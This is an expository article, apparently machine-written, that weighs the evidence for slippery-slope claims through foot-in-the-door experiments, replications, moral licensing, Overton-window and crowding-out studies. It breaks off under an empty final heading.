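# Do small steps lead to larger ones? The evidence from foot-in-the-door experiments and gradual policy change

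## What a slippery slope claim predicts, and the 1966 experiments that tested one

People who make a slippery slope argument oppose a modest first step because they think it will make a larger, unwanted one more likely. Opponents of gun registration say that it will lead to confiscation, and opponents of voluntary euthanasia say that allowing it will lead doctors to kill patients who never asked to die. Older metaphors for the same idea include the camel's nose in the tent and the thin end of the wedge. Philosophers have often dismissed the argument as a fallacy. Lawyers have generally taken it more seriously, perhaps because judges have to apply a court's decision in later cases.

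*Slippery Slope Arguments*, Jefferson's survey of the philosophical literature, distinguishes two kinds of slippery slope argument. A logical slope argument holds that anyone who accepts step A has no good reason to refuse step B, because the two do not differ in any way that matters morally. An empirical slope argument predicts that people who accept A will go on to accept B, whether or not they have good reason to. Debate about principles can settle a logical argument, but an empirical one must be judged case by case, using evidence about a particular society and the pressures within it.

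The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), put the prediction in a testable form. He defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a first decision, A, perhaps attractive in itself, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, B, that the person weighing A opposes. From here on, "slope claim" means a prediction that taking a first step, A, raises the chance of a later, larger step, B.

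Volokh's definition requires that A make B more likely. B does not have to become inevitable, or even probable; a rise from 5 percent to 15 would be enough. A sensible person may be able to draw a line between A and B, but Volokh asks whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw it there. A minority who fail to do so can be enough to bring about B if they hold the swing votes.

### Why "first A, then B" is not enough

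The quantity to measure is therefore a difference:

effect of A = (chance of B after A) − (chance of B without A)

Both chances are for the same person, group or place over the same years. Nobody can observe both, since a country either registers guns or it doesn't. A researcher can instead look for a comparison case, a similar person, group or place that did not take step A. How similar the comparison case is matters a great deal, as an invented example shows.

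In a hypothetical group of 100 places, 50 are sympathetic to some cause and 50 are hostile. Forty of the sympathetic places and ten of the hostile ones adopt A. Some years later, 40 percent of the sympathetic places and 10 percent of the hostile ones adopt B. The example assumes that A has no effect on B, so within each group the rate is the same whether or not a place adopted A.

| | Places with A | B follows | Places without A | B follows |
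|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Hostile | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

The 18-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from sympathy, since the upper rows show no difference within each kind of place. Sympathy is a common cause, meaning that it produces both A and B, so B follows A without A having caused it. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the slope is slippery, because B is more than twice as common where A came first. Real places aren't labeled by sympathy, so a researcher has to guess at it from polls or past votes, and a poor guess leaves part of the false gap in place.

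A raw comparison can also hide a real slope if legislators grant A as a consolation mainly where B has no chance.

Random assignment is the best remedy. If a coin toss had decided which places adopted A, about 25 places of each kind would have adopted it and about 25 would not, and B would have appeared in about a quarter of each group. Legislatures don't adopt laws at random, which is the main reason slope claims about laws are so hard to check.

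The debate over euthanasia in the Netherlands shows why a slippery slope claim needs a comparison. A national survey of Dutch doctors for 1990 found about a thousand deaths in which a doctor had ended a patient's life without an explicit request. Critics abroad took the figure as proof that permitting voluntary euthanasia leads to the non-voluntary kind. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, replied that the critics also needed to show that such deaths had risen because of legalization, and that they were more common in the Netherlands than in places that had kept the ban.

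Neither could be shown. Dutch law had in effect permitted voluntary euthanasia since 1984, six years before the first survey, so nobody knows the earlier rate. After 1990 the rate barely changed, going from 0.8 percent of all deaths that year to 0.7 percent in both 1995 and 2001. These figures are evidence against a continuing rise, but the rate could have jumped in the six years before the first survey.

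Comparisons between countries were mixed. In the figures Lewis collects for 2001 and 2002, the Dutch rate was 0.60 percent. Among countries that still prohibited euthanasia, the rate was higher in Belgium (1.5 percent, from a survey of only Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region) and Denmark (0.67 percent), but lower in Sweden (0.23 percent) and Italy (0.06 percent). The rates are hard to compare because health systems differ and doctors may be less candid about an act that could send them to prison.

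A 1998 survey had put the rate in Flanders at 3.2 percent, so it halved in about four years, all before Belgium changed its law. If Belgium had legalized euthanasia in 1999, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the law look like the cause of the fall. Even a clear rise in the Dutch rate would not have shown that legalization caused it, because something else could have caused both. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whom Lewis quotes, point out that Dutch attitudes may have shifted first and the law followed.

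### How A could lead to B

Critics of slippery slope claims often ask why anyone who can refuse B today should be unable to refuse it tomorrow. Volokh answers that A can make B easier in several quite different ways, which the image of a single slope obscures. His running example is gun registration (A) leading to gun confiscation (B).

A law can change attitudes. Voters with little time to study a question may treat the existence of a law as a sign that the idea behind it is sound. If guns must be registered, for example, they may come to see owning one as a privilege that the state grants and can withdraw. Opinion research can help test this, especially experiments that tell a random half of the respondents that a law already exists.

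Laboratory work on how people sort cases into categories also fits the attitude route. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, asked people whether a region had enough wild animal species to deserve protected status as an area of natural beauty. Some participants who had said no changed their minds after learning that a similar region had received the status. But counting species is very different from judging a moral question, where people disagree about which cases are alike. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, find only a few lines of empirical research on what drives slippery slope thinking, and much of it concerns why people believe slope arguments rather than whether the slopes exist.

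People may also tolerate a series of small changes without changing their minds. Hardly anyone owns a .50-caliber rifle, so a ban on that one weapon meets little opposition, but a series of such bans can add up to a restriction that the same public would have fought if it had come all at once. To test this, a researcher would compare the opposition to one large change with the opposition to the same change made in small steps, using press coverage, donations or votes. Small steps do not always meet less opposition. Volokh concedes that people who hate every tax increase may fight ten small ones harder than one big one.

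Political momentum works through a movement's reputation. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a handgun control measure, in May 1991, its supporters announced that the National Rifle Association had lost its hold on Congress. A legislator who believed them had less to fear from voting for the next gun law. But that October the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of "assault weapon" to its crime bill, an early sign against the momentum theory in this case. Testing the theory requires comparing how legislators, donors and activists behave after a narrow win and after a narrow defeat.

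A first step can also change who holds political power, as an example from Volokh shows. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half own none and favor it by 75 to 25. The ban has 47.5 percent support and fails. Then a law requires costly safety classes for new buyers, and over the years owners shrink to 40 percent of voters. Support rises to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 75 = 53 percent, and the ban passes, although opinion within each group is the same as before. Evidence for this route comes from counting how many people own, earn or receive the thing in question and how they vote, since a study that measured only changes in opinion would miss it.

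Finally, A can make B cheaper or easier to carry out. To confiscate unregistered guns, the police would have to search every home, whereas a register would give them the owners' addresses. Budgets, enforcement records and the use of the register would show whether this happened. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks the registers probably helped, but grants that no one can be sure. Of the ways registration could lead to confiscation, he finds only this one fairly plausible, including the possibility that a register would give the police grounds for a search warrant they would otherwise lack.

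An opposing effect may counteract any of these routes. Registration could prompt gun owners to organize, or prove so useless that voters turn against gun control in general, and A would then make B less likely. Volokh wanted to include case studies of actual slippery slopes in law, but left them out because it is so hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

### The soap survey and the sign in the yard

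Narrowing the claim to one person and two requests removes most of that difficulty. The psychologists Freedman and Fraser did this in *Compliance without pressure* (1966), using what salesmen call getting a foot in the door. The foot-in-the-door effect is that people agree to a large request more often if someone first asked them for a small favor. In terms of a slope claim, A is the small request, B is consent to the large one, and the comparison case is a similar person who received no small request.

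For Experiment I, the researchers picked women in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory and put 36 in each of four groups. A man called the women in three of the groups on behalf of a "California Consumers' Group", and this first call differed between groups. Three days later he called again and made a large request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours, free to go through the cupboards, to list and classify her household products. The control group received only the call with this request.

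| Earlier contact | Accepted the home inventory |
|---|---|
| Caller asked for answers to a soap survey, and carried it out if she agreed | 52.8% (19 women) |
| Caller asked for the same, but put no questions to those who agreed | 33.3% (12 women) |
| Caller described the group and its survey, and requested nothing | 27.8% (10 women) |
| No earlier contact | 22.2% (8 women) |

The two middle groups help separate the possible causes of the effect. Familiarity alone added only two acceptances to the eight in the control group, which suggests that trust in a familiar voice explains little of the effect. Compared with the control group, agreeing to a survey that never took place added four acceptances, and answering the survey added eleven, a difference of about 31 percentage points.

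Only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the inventory. Freedman and Fraser kept the refusers in the figures, which makes the comparison fair. If they had dropped them, the survey group would show 19 acceptances out of roughly 24 women, or 79 percent, and the gap over the control group would grow to 57 points. But the control group also includes uncooperative women, and nobody can tell which they are. With refusers removed from only one group, a cooperative temperament would have played the same role as sympathy among the hundred places, producing both the small yes and the large one.

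*The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post from the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning that goes through the paper closely, correctly notes that the published percentages understate compliance among women who agreed to the small request. The lower published figure is still the right one for judging a slope claim, because the women were randomly selected to be asked but decided for themselves whether to agree.

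In Experiment II, experimenters went door to door and varied how similar the first request was to the second. An experimenter asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, and the topic was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful, which made four groups. A fifth group received no first visit. About two weeks later, a different experimenter asked all five groups for permission to put a very large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard for a week or more. A photograph showed such a sign hiding much of a house.

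Of the people first asked to put up a small safe-driving sign, 76.0 percent agreed to the large request. In the other three combinations, between 47.4 and 47.8 percent agreed, compared with 16.7 percent in the control group. The second experimenter did not know who had received which request, so he could not have been warmer, even by accident, toward the people he expected to agree. Experiment I lacked that protection because the same man made both calls.

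The 48 percent result is more interesting than the 76 percent result, which could be explained by a small traffic sign making people care about traffic. Signing a petition about the beauty of California nearly tripled consent to an ugly sign about driving, even though the cause, the task and the person at the door were all different. Freedman and Fraser tentatively suggested that compliance had changed how people saw themselves. A resident who had said yes once might come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", someone who acts on his beliefs and helps good causes. They added that they could not tell from their data whether this explanation or another was correct. The idea is close to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behavior.

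These estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. With 36 women in each group, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 31-point gap in Experiment I runs from about 9 points to about 52, so the effect could be modest or very large. The 11-point gap between women who only agreed to the survey and those who had no earlier contact could easily be due to chance. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) note in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that no later study has obtained an effect as large as the original.

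A further weakness of Experiment II is that it assigned its 112 participants to conditions by block. This kept neighbors from comparing different requests, but people on the same block tend to have similar incomes, pride in their lawns and attitudes toward canvassers. Twenty-five households on a few blocks therefore provide less information than 25 scattered ones, and a difference between blocks can be mistaken for a difference between conditions. The paper also doesn't report how many people agreed to the small requests in this experiment, only that the four groups did not differ much. Some later accounts report that nearly everyone agreed, but Macmillan Learning could find no basis for that in the text.

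In Experiment I, the familiarization group was added after the other three were complete, so women were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups. Its 27.8 percent is therefore a weaker control for familiarity than it appears in the table. Both experiments also stopped once people had answered the larger request. No team of men came to open the cupboards and nobody dug a hole in a lawn, so the results only show what people say they will accept, and some would surely have backed out when the work was about to start.

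Freedman and Fraser noted that the situation they studied was special. The requests appeared to come from nonprofit service organizations. Freedman and Fraser chose safe driving and a beautiful California as the causes in Experiment II because they assumed practically everyone favored both. They wrote that it remained to be shown whether the technique would work for selling a product, a political candidate or a dogma.

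A second difference between the experiments and lawmaking is who faces the larger step. In both experiments, it was the person who had taken the small one. Volokh expressly sets that case aside, because someone weighing a gun or euthanasia law mostly fears what others will do once it passes. A change in how people see themselves could contribute to the attitude route if enough voters felt they had taken part in the first step. But it has no bearing on whether a gun register makes confiscation easier or a safety class reduces the number of gun owners.

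## How reliable the foot-in-the-door effect is, and what explains it

Psychologists have run hundreds of foot-in-the-door experiments since 1966, and in many of them they asked people only to answer a questionnaire. One common scale for comparing the results is the correlation r, which here runs from 0, if the first request made no difference, to 1, if everyone who received it agreed to the second and nobody in the control group did. In Freedman and Fraser's Experiment I, 53 percent of those who received the first request agreed to the second, compared with 22 percent of the control group, which gives an r of about 0.32. The same result is about 0.75 on another scale, g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

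Beaman and colleagues (1983), Dillard and colleagues (1984), and Fern and colleagues (1986) pooled the early experiments in meta-analyses and found that the effect was real. But Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski note in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that effect sizes in such reviews tend to be low.

A much larger and more recent analysis gives a usable figure. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, collected 217 effect sizes from 31,242 people. In these experiments some participants first did, recalled or imagined something good, and the researchers compared what they did next with the behavior of a control group. A good act reliably led to more good behavior only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, meaning requests to help, volunteer or give. There g was 0.44, with a 95 percent confidence interval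 from 0.29 to 0.59. (The paper prints these numbers with a minus sign, because its coding treats consistency as negative and backsliding as positive.)

A g of 0.44 is roughly an r of 0.21. If 22 percent of people would agree to a large request with no smaller one before it, as in Experiment I, then about 39 percent would agree after a small one. That gain of 17 percentage points is a little over half the original 31, but the two results are compatible because the original estimate was so imprecise. Freedman and Fraser probably studied a real effect of moderate size and got a high estimate by chance. Even 17 points may be too high, because an average of published studies overstates the effect if researchers don't publish the studies that fail to find it.

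### The original experiment, repeated in Poland and Ukraine

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski ran a direct replication of the 1966 procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell over the decade.

They attribute the results to the procedure's "high ecological validity", or closeness to real life. On this account, the request for a home inventory was already odd in 1966, and by 2013 it may have made people suspect that the caller was planning a burglary.

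Falling compliance can hide an effect that still exists. If only 2 percent of a control group agreed to the large request, an effect of the usual size would raise that to about 4 percent, and a researcher would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If 22 percent of the control group agreed, about 110 people per group would be enough.

But compliance in 2013 cannot explain why the meta-analyses of the 1980s already reported small effects. An inflated original result better explains the gap between the 1966 result and later averages. At least one other old compliance experiment has also held up. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated a 1975 test of the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone asks for a very large favor, accepts a refusal and then asks for a smaller one. The technique still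 worked, with compliance similar to that of 45 years earlier. In Ukraine, the request may have lost its effect between 2003 and 2013, but chance alone can also produce a significant result in one year and an insignificant one in another.

### When the second request is costly

Many slope claims concern a second step that people would find hard to accept, so it matters whether the effect holds when the large request is demanding. Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, tried to use the technique to recruit blood donors on university campuses. Unlike Freedman and Fraser, they also checked who turned up to donate.

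In the first experiment, volunteers asked students to put a Red Cross poster on their dormitory doors and then, either immediately or some days later, to give a pint of blood. Of those who had agreed to the poster, 54 percent promised to donate, compared with 53 percent of students who received only the second request. In each group, 26 percent turned up to donate. The second experiment was done by telephone, and the first request was to answer a few questions about blood donation, put up the poster, or recruit four friends. After these requests, 26 percent promised to donate, compared with 20 percent of the control group, and only four of the 135 students in the experiment came to the donation center.

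The third experiment repeated these requests in person and produced one apparent success: 31 percent of the poster group turned up, compared with 6 percent of the control group. Foss and Dempsey attribute this to the poster group having happened to include more people who had given blood before (47 percent, against 37 percent of the control group). But previous donors turned up at a rate of 24 percent and everyone else at 8 percent, so ten extra points of previous donors should add less than two points to turnout. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the three experiments compared nine groups on two measures each, and eighteen comparisons should produce about one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold.

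Foss and Dempsey concluded that the technique does not work for blood donation and probably does little for other psychologically costly acts, though they called it "risky" to extend the finding to every costly behavior. The samples justify that caution. Averaged over the three experiments, a first request raised promises to donate by about 7 points, with an interval from −5 to 18, so an effect of the usual size is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. Later results on blood donation are inconsistent, according to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*.

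Foss and Dempsey reported no significant difference in blood donor sign-ups in any of their three experiments, and subtitled their paper "A Limiting Case". Oddly, Ferguson and colleagues later cited the paper in a review as an example of consistency, writing that students who helped to promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up as donors.

### Good acts that license bad ones, and bad acts that lead to worse

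People who worry about slippery slopes usually fear that a small wrong will make a greater one easier, or that someone will later use a decent first step as an excuse. They don't usually worry about kind acts leading to kinder ones.

In the second pattern, which psychologists call moral licensing, people behave worse after a good act, as if it had earned them permission. In the best-known demonstration, from 2001, participants who had been given the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. A replication across many laboratories found the same pattern, but the effect shrank from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable licensing effect (g = 0.25) in studies that measured bad behavior afterwards, such as cheating, but not in studies that measured whether people did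 less good.

The licensing literature also has a problem with publication bias. Two earlier meta-analyses put the average effect at about 0.3, but both left out experiments in which the researchers had not predicted licensing. In 2019, Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the same data with better methods for detecting unpublished failures and found a much smaller average effect, possibly zero.

Ferguson and colleagues pooled another 132 effect sizes, from 14,443 people who had done, recalled or imagined something wrong, to test whether one bad act leads to another. They found no reliable tendency for this under any of the conditions they examined. The only reliable result was compensation, meaning that these people did more good afterwards (g = 0.27).

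That is real evidence against a general slide into wrongdoing, but remembering a past lie and then deciding whether to give to charity is very different from telling a series of bigger and bigger lies. Experiments that increase the temptation step by step are more relevant, and two of them have conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh et al., 2015) reported that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when a large temptation arrived suddenly. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) found that people were more willing to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had to approach it gradually. Whether small steps make wrongdoing more likely may depend on the kind of wrongdoing, and anyone who cites one of these experiments to support a slippery slope claim should also account for the other.

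### Do people infer that they are helpful?

Bem's self-perception theory turns Freedman and Fraser's guess about self-image into a testable sequence. A woman who agrees to a small favor first looks for a reason in her circumstances, such as being paid or having no choice. If she finds none, she concludes that she must be a helpful sort of person. Agreeing to a larger request later fits her new picture of herself.

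If this is right, the effect should disappear when people have an obvious outside reason for doing the first favor, and refusing the first request should make them see themselves as less helpful. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested the prediction about refusal by telephone. They asked some people to answer 8 questions, a request almost anyone would accept, and others to answer 50, which almost everyone would refuse. A caller from a different organization later asked everyone to answer 30.

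Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes two experiments in which some people had an outside reason to agree to the first request. Zuckerman and colleagues asked people to take part in a five-minute telephone discussion about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked them for a 25-minute interview. Seymour Uranowitz asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for either a one-dollar bill or a wallet he had lost. A lost wallet is such a good reason to help that the favor reveals little about the helper. Uranowitz then recorded whether the women told a second experimenter that she had dropped a parcel.

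| Experiment | No first request | First favor, no strong outside reason | First request refused, or strong outside reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and Cunningham | 33.3% | 51.9% | 21.9% (refused) |
| Zuckerman and colleagues | 45% | 64.3% | 33.3% (payment) |
| Uranowitz | 35% | 80% | 45% (lost wallet) |

All three patterns fit the theory. The 45-point gain in the supermarket is larger than the one in Experiment I, so Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski go too far in writing that nobody has matched the original effect since. But Snyder and Cunningham had only about 30 people in each of the groups that received a first call. The 30-point gap between those two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 19-point gain over the control group could be. The payment result is also stronger than the theory predicts. If money only keeps people from concluding that they are helpful, paid people should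 agree as often as the control group, yet they agreed 12 points less often. Perhaps some of them had come to expect a fee.

These tests are indirect, because nobody asked the participants how they saw themselves. Gorassini and Olson asked in 1995. They had people spend five or ten minutes helping to set up a psychology experiment, measured how altruistic they thought they were, and then asked them to take part in a long study. Self-rated altruism and agreement both went up, but the people who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely than the control group to agree. This is a serious problem for the theory, according to which people agree because their view of themselves has changed.

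A 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell did support the self-perception explanation. Participants who had written a short statement in support of homeless people rated themselves as more altruistic immediately afterwards, and this rating predicted who would agree to join an effort to help the homeless several days later. Dolinski (2009), reviewing the evidence in *People in a freezer*, knew of no other experiment that had directly supported the explanation. Gamian-Wilk (2017) still argues in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* that changes in self-image can raise compliance.

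Dolinski's own objection is that self-perception theorists ignore the other requests people receive between the experimenter's two. He had twelve students keep diaries for four days and another twelve send a text message each time someone asked them for something. The first group received 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76 percent of them, while the second received 11.8 and agreed to 62 percent. At those rates, a resident in Freedman and Fraser's two-week experiment would have refused somewhere between 30 and 60 other requests after signing the petition. If each yes makes people feel helpful and each no makes them feel unhelpful, signing one petition should make no noticeable difference to how helpful they feel two weeks later.

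Twenty-four students from one university provide only weak evidence for the exact rates, and many of the requests were as trivial as asking the time. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact rates. To address it, Dolinski later proposed that people comply with small requests automatically and think about them only when a harder one comes along. They may then remember doing a similar favor and think that this is the kind of thing they do. That would help explain why people were more likely to agree to a large traffic sign after agreeing to a small one than after signing a petition about scenery.

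The broader idea that actions reshape attitudes is also newly in doubt. In induced-compliance experiments, people who freely argue for something they don't believe are supposed to move toward believing it. Bem first proposed self-perception to explain results of this kind. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate the finding failed. *When replication fails* (2024), written by the organizers of that attempt, suggests that participants may not have felt they had a real choice. It also reports that underpowered studies are common in this literature.

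### Several causes, some of them opposed

A desire to be consistent could produce the effect without any change in self-image. Cialdini and colleagues measured how much people valued consistency, then asked them three quick questions and requested that they complete a 50-item questionnaire, all in one phone call. Among people who valued consistency highly, 66 percent of those who answered the quick questions first agreed to the questionnaire, compared with 50 percent of those who had not. Among the rest, the figures were 68 and 71 percent. These results suggest that a desire for consistency plays a role, but a 16-point gap between groups of about 50 could be due to chance.

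Research with children fits either explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues asked children to give up a toy coupon for poor children and, a day or two later, to sort colored paper for children in hospital instead of playing. The first request made no difference to five- and six-year-olds but a clear difference to ten- and eleven-year-olds. Young children may be unable to infer from having helped before that they are helpful people, or they may not yet care about being consistent.

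Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that no single process explains the effect. He lists six that a first request can trigger: self-perception, reactance (resistance to feeling pushed), conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. Some raise agreement to the second request and others lower it, so the technique can succeed, do nothing or backfire depending on their balance. This account fits the uneven results well, but perhaps too easily, because six processes with opposing effects can explain almost any result afterwards. It is useful to the extent that researchers can use it to identify in advance the conditions under which the effect should appear.

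Some of those conditions are fairly clear. Meta-analyses confirm that paying people for the first act removes the effect. An immediate second request from the same person can reverse it. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both the delay and the requester. People agreed more often than the control group if two days had passed or a different person asked, but less often if the same person asked again at once. Reactance is a natural explanation, since someone who has just done a favor may feel used when a bigger request follows immediately. But an immediate second request doesn't always backfire. Peter Reingen raised donations for a heart charity by asking students a few survey questions and then asking for money in the same conversation.

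The effect also depends on the participants. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found that signing a letter about homelessness made students more willing to join a food drive if they had a clear and stable idea of who they were. The first act may not need to succeed. In one of Dolinski's experiments, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist. Of those he asked, 58 percent then agreed to watch a stranger's heavy bag, compared with 34 percent of people he had not stopped.

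Reviewers disagree about whether the size of the first request matters. Self-perception theory predicts that a more demanding favor has a stronger effect because it reveals more about the person who does it, and Burger's review supports this. The meta-analyses of the 1980s found that the difficulty of the first request made little difference, and Foss and Dempsey found no effect from asking students to recruit four friends. Someone who warns that even a trivial first step is dangerous is assuming that the size of the first request matters little. The short time between requests is a more serious limit on applying these experiments to laws. In the studies that Beaman and colleagues pooled, the second request came an average of 4.4 days after the first, while the steps in a slippery-slope claim about legislation are often years apart.

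## Whether a first policy makes the public accept a larger one

Advocates of a large reform can use two strategies that people often confuse. They can win a modest measure first and seek more later, which is what people who make slope claims warn about. Or they can propose an extreme measure, B, only to make the moderate measure they hope to pass, A, look reasonable by comparison. Evidence that extreme proposals help moderate ones therefore does not show that moderate laws lead to extreme ones.

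### Proposing too much on purpose

The second strategy is usually called the Overton window, after Joseph Overton, who was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, in the 1990s. The window is the range of policies politicians can support at a given time without losing public acceptance. His colleague Joseph Lehman, who popularized the idea after Overton's death, stresses that politicians mostly follow the window. Society moves it, through families, churches, the media and campaigners, so a think tank that wants an unpopular policy has to persuade people that the policy is good.

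In a talk that the Mackinac Center summarized, Lehman used schooling in Michigan as his example. Nearly every child once had to attend the local government school unless the parents paid for a private one. Then the state legalized homeschooling and later regulated it less, let families choose among public schools, and introduced charter schools. The earlier laws may have led the public to accept the later ones, or all of them may have followed from a growing taste for school choice. Lehman's account supports the second explanation, since he thinks public acceptance changes first and politicians follow.

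The later, tactical version of the Overton window does not rely on persuading people that an idea is good. *The myth of the Overton Window*, a Slow Boring essay on American politics, quotes advice to activists who want a public health insurance option. It tells them to promote people who demand single-payer insurance for everyone, so that the public option will look conservative by comparison. The tactic does not depend on whether single-payer is a good idea.

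According to a simple theory of judgment, this might work because people often judge an option by its place in the range they are shown. If the only proposals for a minimum wage are $8 and $12 an hour, $12 is the top of the range. If someone also proposes $20, $12 is only a third of the way up.

A political scientist tested the idea in six American survey experiments, published in 2017. Respondents considered a moderately liberal policy and a moderately conservative one, and some, chosen at random, also saw an extreme proposal from one side. The extreme proposal made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and raised support for it. The size of the effect differed between samples, perhaps because online workers lean liberal or read surveys more attentively.

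The extreme proposal made respondents see the moderate policy as closer to the center, but their own positions on the issues showed no sign of becoming more extreme. This is encouraging for supporters of the moderate measure, and it doesn't support the fear that merely airing an extreme idea draws the public toward it. However, a survey lasting a few minutes can't rule out that years of repetition would shift people's positions.

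Research on "radical flanks", the more extreme groups within a social movement, is partly consistent with this. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and methods the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group had used radical methods, such as dousing streets with animal blood, and 5.01 when it had marched peacefully. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

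Support for the moderate group did not clearly differ between participants who had read about a group with a radical aim, ending all human use of animals, and those who had read about a group that wanted better farms. This is some evidence against the tactical Overton window, which is supposed to work through extreme demands. However, one set of experiments measured support for a policy and the other measured support for an organization. Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about one right after the other.

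### Does an extreme proposal backfire?

Slow Boring objects that extreme proposals discredit the whole cause when they are unsound. After activists called for abolishing the police, the effort to remake policing in Minneapolis collapsed, and Democratic leaders came to see even modest police reform as dangerous. Donald Trump's harsh language on immigration did not make his restrictions look moderate, and support for immigration rose to a record high.

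These examples are suggestive, but neither has a comparison case. Police reform might have stalled without the slogan. Opinion on immigration could have shifted in reaction to what Trump's government did rather than to how he talked, and opinion often turns against the policies of whoever is in power. Even by the essay's account, the contrast sometimes works. Its example is Joe Biden's health plan, which would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012 but seemed moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance.

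Most of the experimental evidence for a backlash concerns whoever makes the extreme proposal. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* (2024) reports that being extreme reduced candidates' support by 16 percentage points on average, and that voters also punished extreme candidates from their own party. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it had a radical aim. *The Radical Flank* describes two experiments on violent and nonviolent activists. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in one experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the other.

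So the damage may be limited to the radicals if the public can tell them apart from the moderates. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radical ones. A politician gets no such benefit if she adopts the extreme demand or her opponents convince the public that she supports it.

### When a mild measure crowds out a strong one

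In climate politics, policy sequencing means that governments adopt easier policies first to make harder ones feasible later. For example, subsidies for clean energy might make it easier to introduce a carbon price. But a mild measure can also cause crowding out, where support for a larger measure falls because a smaller one is available or already in place.

Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested for crowding out in six experiments published in 2019. The strong measure was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a default rule, or "nudge", under which electricity companies would enroll households in a green energy plan they could leave at any time. In the first experiment, participants imagined being policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the default rule, both or neither. Everyone had read about both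 policies, so the groups differed only in what they were allowed to choose.

| Experiment | Support for the tax, alone or decided first | Support for the tax, with the default rule on offer or decided first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with about 400 people | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but the default rule concerned pensions | 44% | 44% |
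| Decisions made one after the other | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

The repeat experiment alone would not be convincing, because its 8-point drop in support has a 95 percent interval from −1 to 18. But support fell in every comparison where both policies concerned the climate, and the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations. A default rule for pensions made no difference to support for the tax, which suggests that the drop was not caused by a general dislike of adopting two policies at once.

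In the early experiments, participants considered the two options together, so the results show how people respond when a mild alternative is available, while a slope claim is about whether adopting one policy changes support for a later one. The later experiments test this more directly, because some participants decided on the default rule before they were asked about the tax. Their support for the tax was about as low as that of participants who decided on both together. But only minutes passed between the decisions, and nobody had lived under either policy.

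The effect resembles moral licensing, but the last experiment suggests that people drop the tax because they hope a painless policy, such as the default rule, will be enough. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who decided on it first and 60 percent among those who decided on the default rule first. Explaining that the rule would do little about total emissions was enough to bring support in the second group back up to 72 percent, and explaining that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes brought it to 73 percent. Neither explanation reduced support for the default rule.

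Crowding out and the tactical Overton window may both occur because people judge a proposal by comparison with others, so a moderate one looks mild beside an extreme one and a strong one looks harsh beside a mild one. If so, opponents of carbon taxes should welcome green defaults, whereas a slippery-slope argument implies they should resist them.

### Evidence that an easy first step helps

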